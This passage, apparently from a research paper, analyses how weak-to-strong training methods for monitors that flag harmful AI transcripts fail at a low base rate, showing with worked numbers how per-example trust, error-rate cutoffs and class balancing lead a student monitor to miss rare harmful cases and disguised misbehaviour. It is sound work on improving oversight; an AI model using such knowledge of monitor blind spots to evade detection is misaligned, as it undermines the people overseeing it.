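In the running example, however, the first correction doesn't produce balanced data. Balancing by the supervisor's flags means taking the 575 flagged transcripts and 575 others. The flagged half contains 80 harmful transcripts and the other half about one, so only 7% of the sample is harmful.

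### Deciding example by example

Several recent methods avoid a batch-level quota by deciding for each example whether to trust the supervisor. Lang and colleagues' selective training method adds a second output to the student, which estimates the probability that the student can answer correctly. If this probability exceeds 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, slightly smoothed towards the labels of similar examples in the batch. The second output is trained on true labels from a different dataset of science questions.

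With a GPT-2 supervisor, selective training reached a PGR of 0.65 on science questions, against 0.61 for the auxiliary confidence loss. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, selective training reached 0.15 and the auxiliary confidence loss −0.11. The knowledge predictor transferred well to other science questions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its AUROC on school mathematics was 0.48, no better than guessing.

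The method sets no quota, but its cutoff reintroduces a class prior. In the normal example at a base rate of 1%, suppose the second output gives the correct probability that the student's answer is right. The student is then more than 80% confident in "harmless" for 73 of the 100 harmful transcripts, and trains itself to miss them. It is more than 80% confident in "harmful" for only two. If the second output were trained on balanced data instead, the student would correctly label 62 harmful transcripts as harmful, but would also give that label to about 450 harmless ones. Lang and colleagues kept their classes balanced, where neither problem appears.

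Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label is correct. They then train the student only on the labels with the highest scores. The network needs true labels from a related dataset, and it became less reliable when they applied it to a different type of task.

On multiple-choice questions, students recovered between 93% and 114% of the improvement that finetuning on true labels gave over their original performance. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a series of models in which each student became the next supervisor. The last one solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the weakest model and about 40% when it learned from the same number of true labels. This is partly because the selected puzzles were easier. Choosing equally easy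 puzzles at random recovered some of the benefit for smaller students, but not for larger ones.

Selecting labels that are probably correct favours the common class. In the running example, 99.8% of the supervisor's "harmless" labels are correct, but only 14% of its flags are. A trust function based only on these rates would rank every "harmless" label above every flag, so its top 5,000 labels would include no flags. For a correct flag to rank as high as an average "harmless" label, its activations would have to be about 2,900 times as likely among correct flags as among wrong ones. Preferring easy examples would worsen the problem by removing well-disguised misbehaviour.

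Uzunoğlu and colleagues also propose choosing the cutoff from a limit on label errors. On a small labelled set, they find the lowest cutoff θ for which

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

stays below the limit, where n is the number of selected examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. But an overall error rate says little about a rare class. The supervisor's labels on the 10,000 transcripts are wrong 5.15% of the time, so with enough labelled examples a limit of 10% would accept all of them, including 495 false alarms. A limit of 1% could be met by discarding every flag. A separate limit for each predicted class would expose both problems, but the labelled set would need enough flagged transcripts to measure it.

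Switching between losses can separate the classes in the same way. Xu and colleagues combine ordinary and reverse cross-entropy according to the supervisor's confidence, with a cutoff that puts a chosen percentage of examples in the low-confidence group. If the soft labels from the supervisor in the running example are calibrated, the examples it flags get its least confident label (0.14), so any percentage above 5.75% puts all of them in that group.

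A developer could prevent these effects by selecting the most trusted labels within each predicted class. This requires choosing how many labels to take from each class, which again sets a class prior, but explicitly.

### The case for keeping one half

A fixed equal prior doesn't depend on an estimate that may come out as zero, can't drift as the student changes, and rules out the collapse in which the student labels every transcript harmless. Some recent methods balance the classes on purpose. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) takes the same number of most confident examples from each predicted class and calls class balance the most important aspect of choosing pseudo-labels. For pairs of chatbot replies in random order, one half is the correct prior.

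A developer might try to give monitoring a known class prior by asking which of two transcripts is more harmful and randomizing their order, which makes the prior one half. But at a base rate of 1%, about 98% of random pairs contain no harmful transcript, so the answer would have to depend on some other difference between the two.

An equal prior suits single transcripts when someone can rebalance the data, which requires labels. Even *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), which adapts semi-supervised learning to data with rare classes, uses a labelled, balanced validation set to guide training. If about 1% of transcripts are harmful, a team would have to read about 10,000 random transcripts to find 100 harmful ones for such a set.

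The supervisor's flags cannot replace an estimate of the class prior. On the sample of 575 flagged and 575 unflagged transcripts, a rule that marks half of each batch as harmful would mark about 575, of which at most 81 are harmful. Its precision would be at most about 14%, no better than the supervisor's.

Reading all 575 flagged transcripts, at five minutes each, would take people about 48 hours and would find the 80 harmful ones. Adding 80 checked harmless transcripts gives a small training set in which the true share of harmful transcripts is one half. Subtracting 4.60 from the student's log-odds after training adjusts its probabilities to a base rate of 1%. The set still lacks the 20 harmful transcripts that the supervisor missed, which a stronger student was supposed to find.
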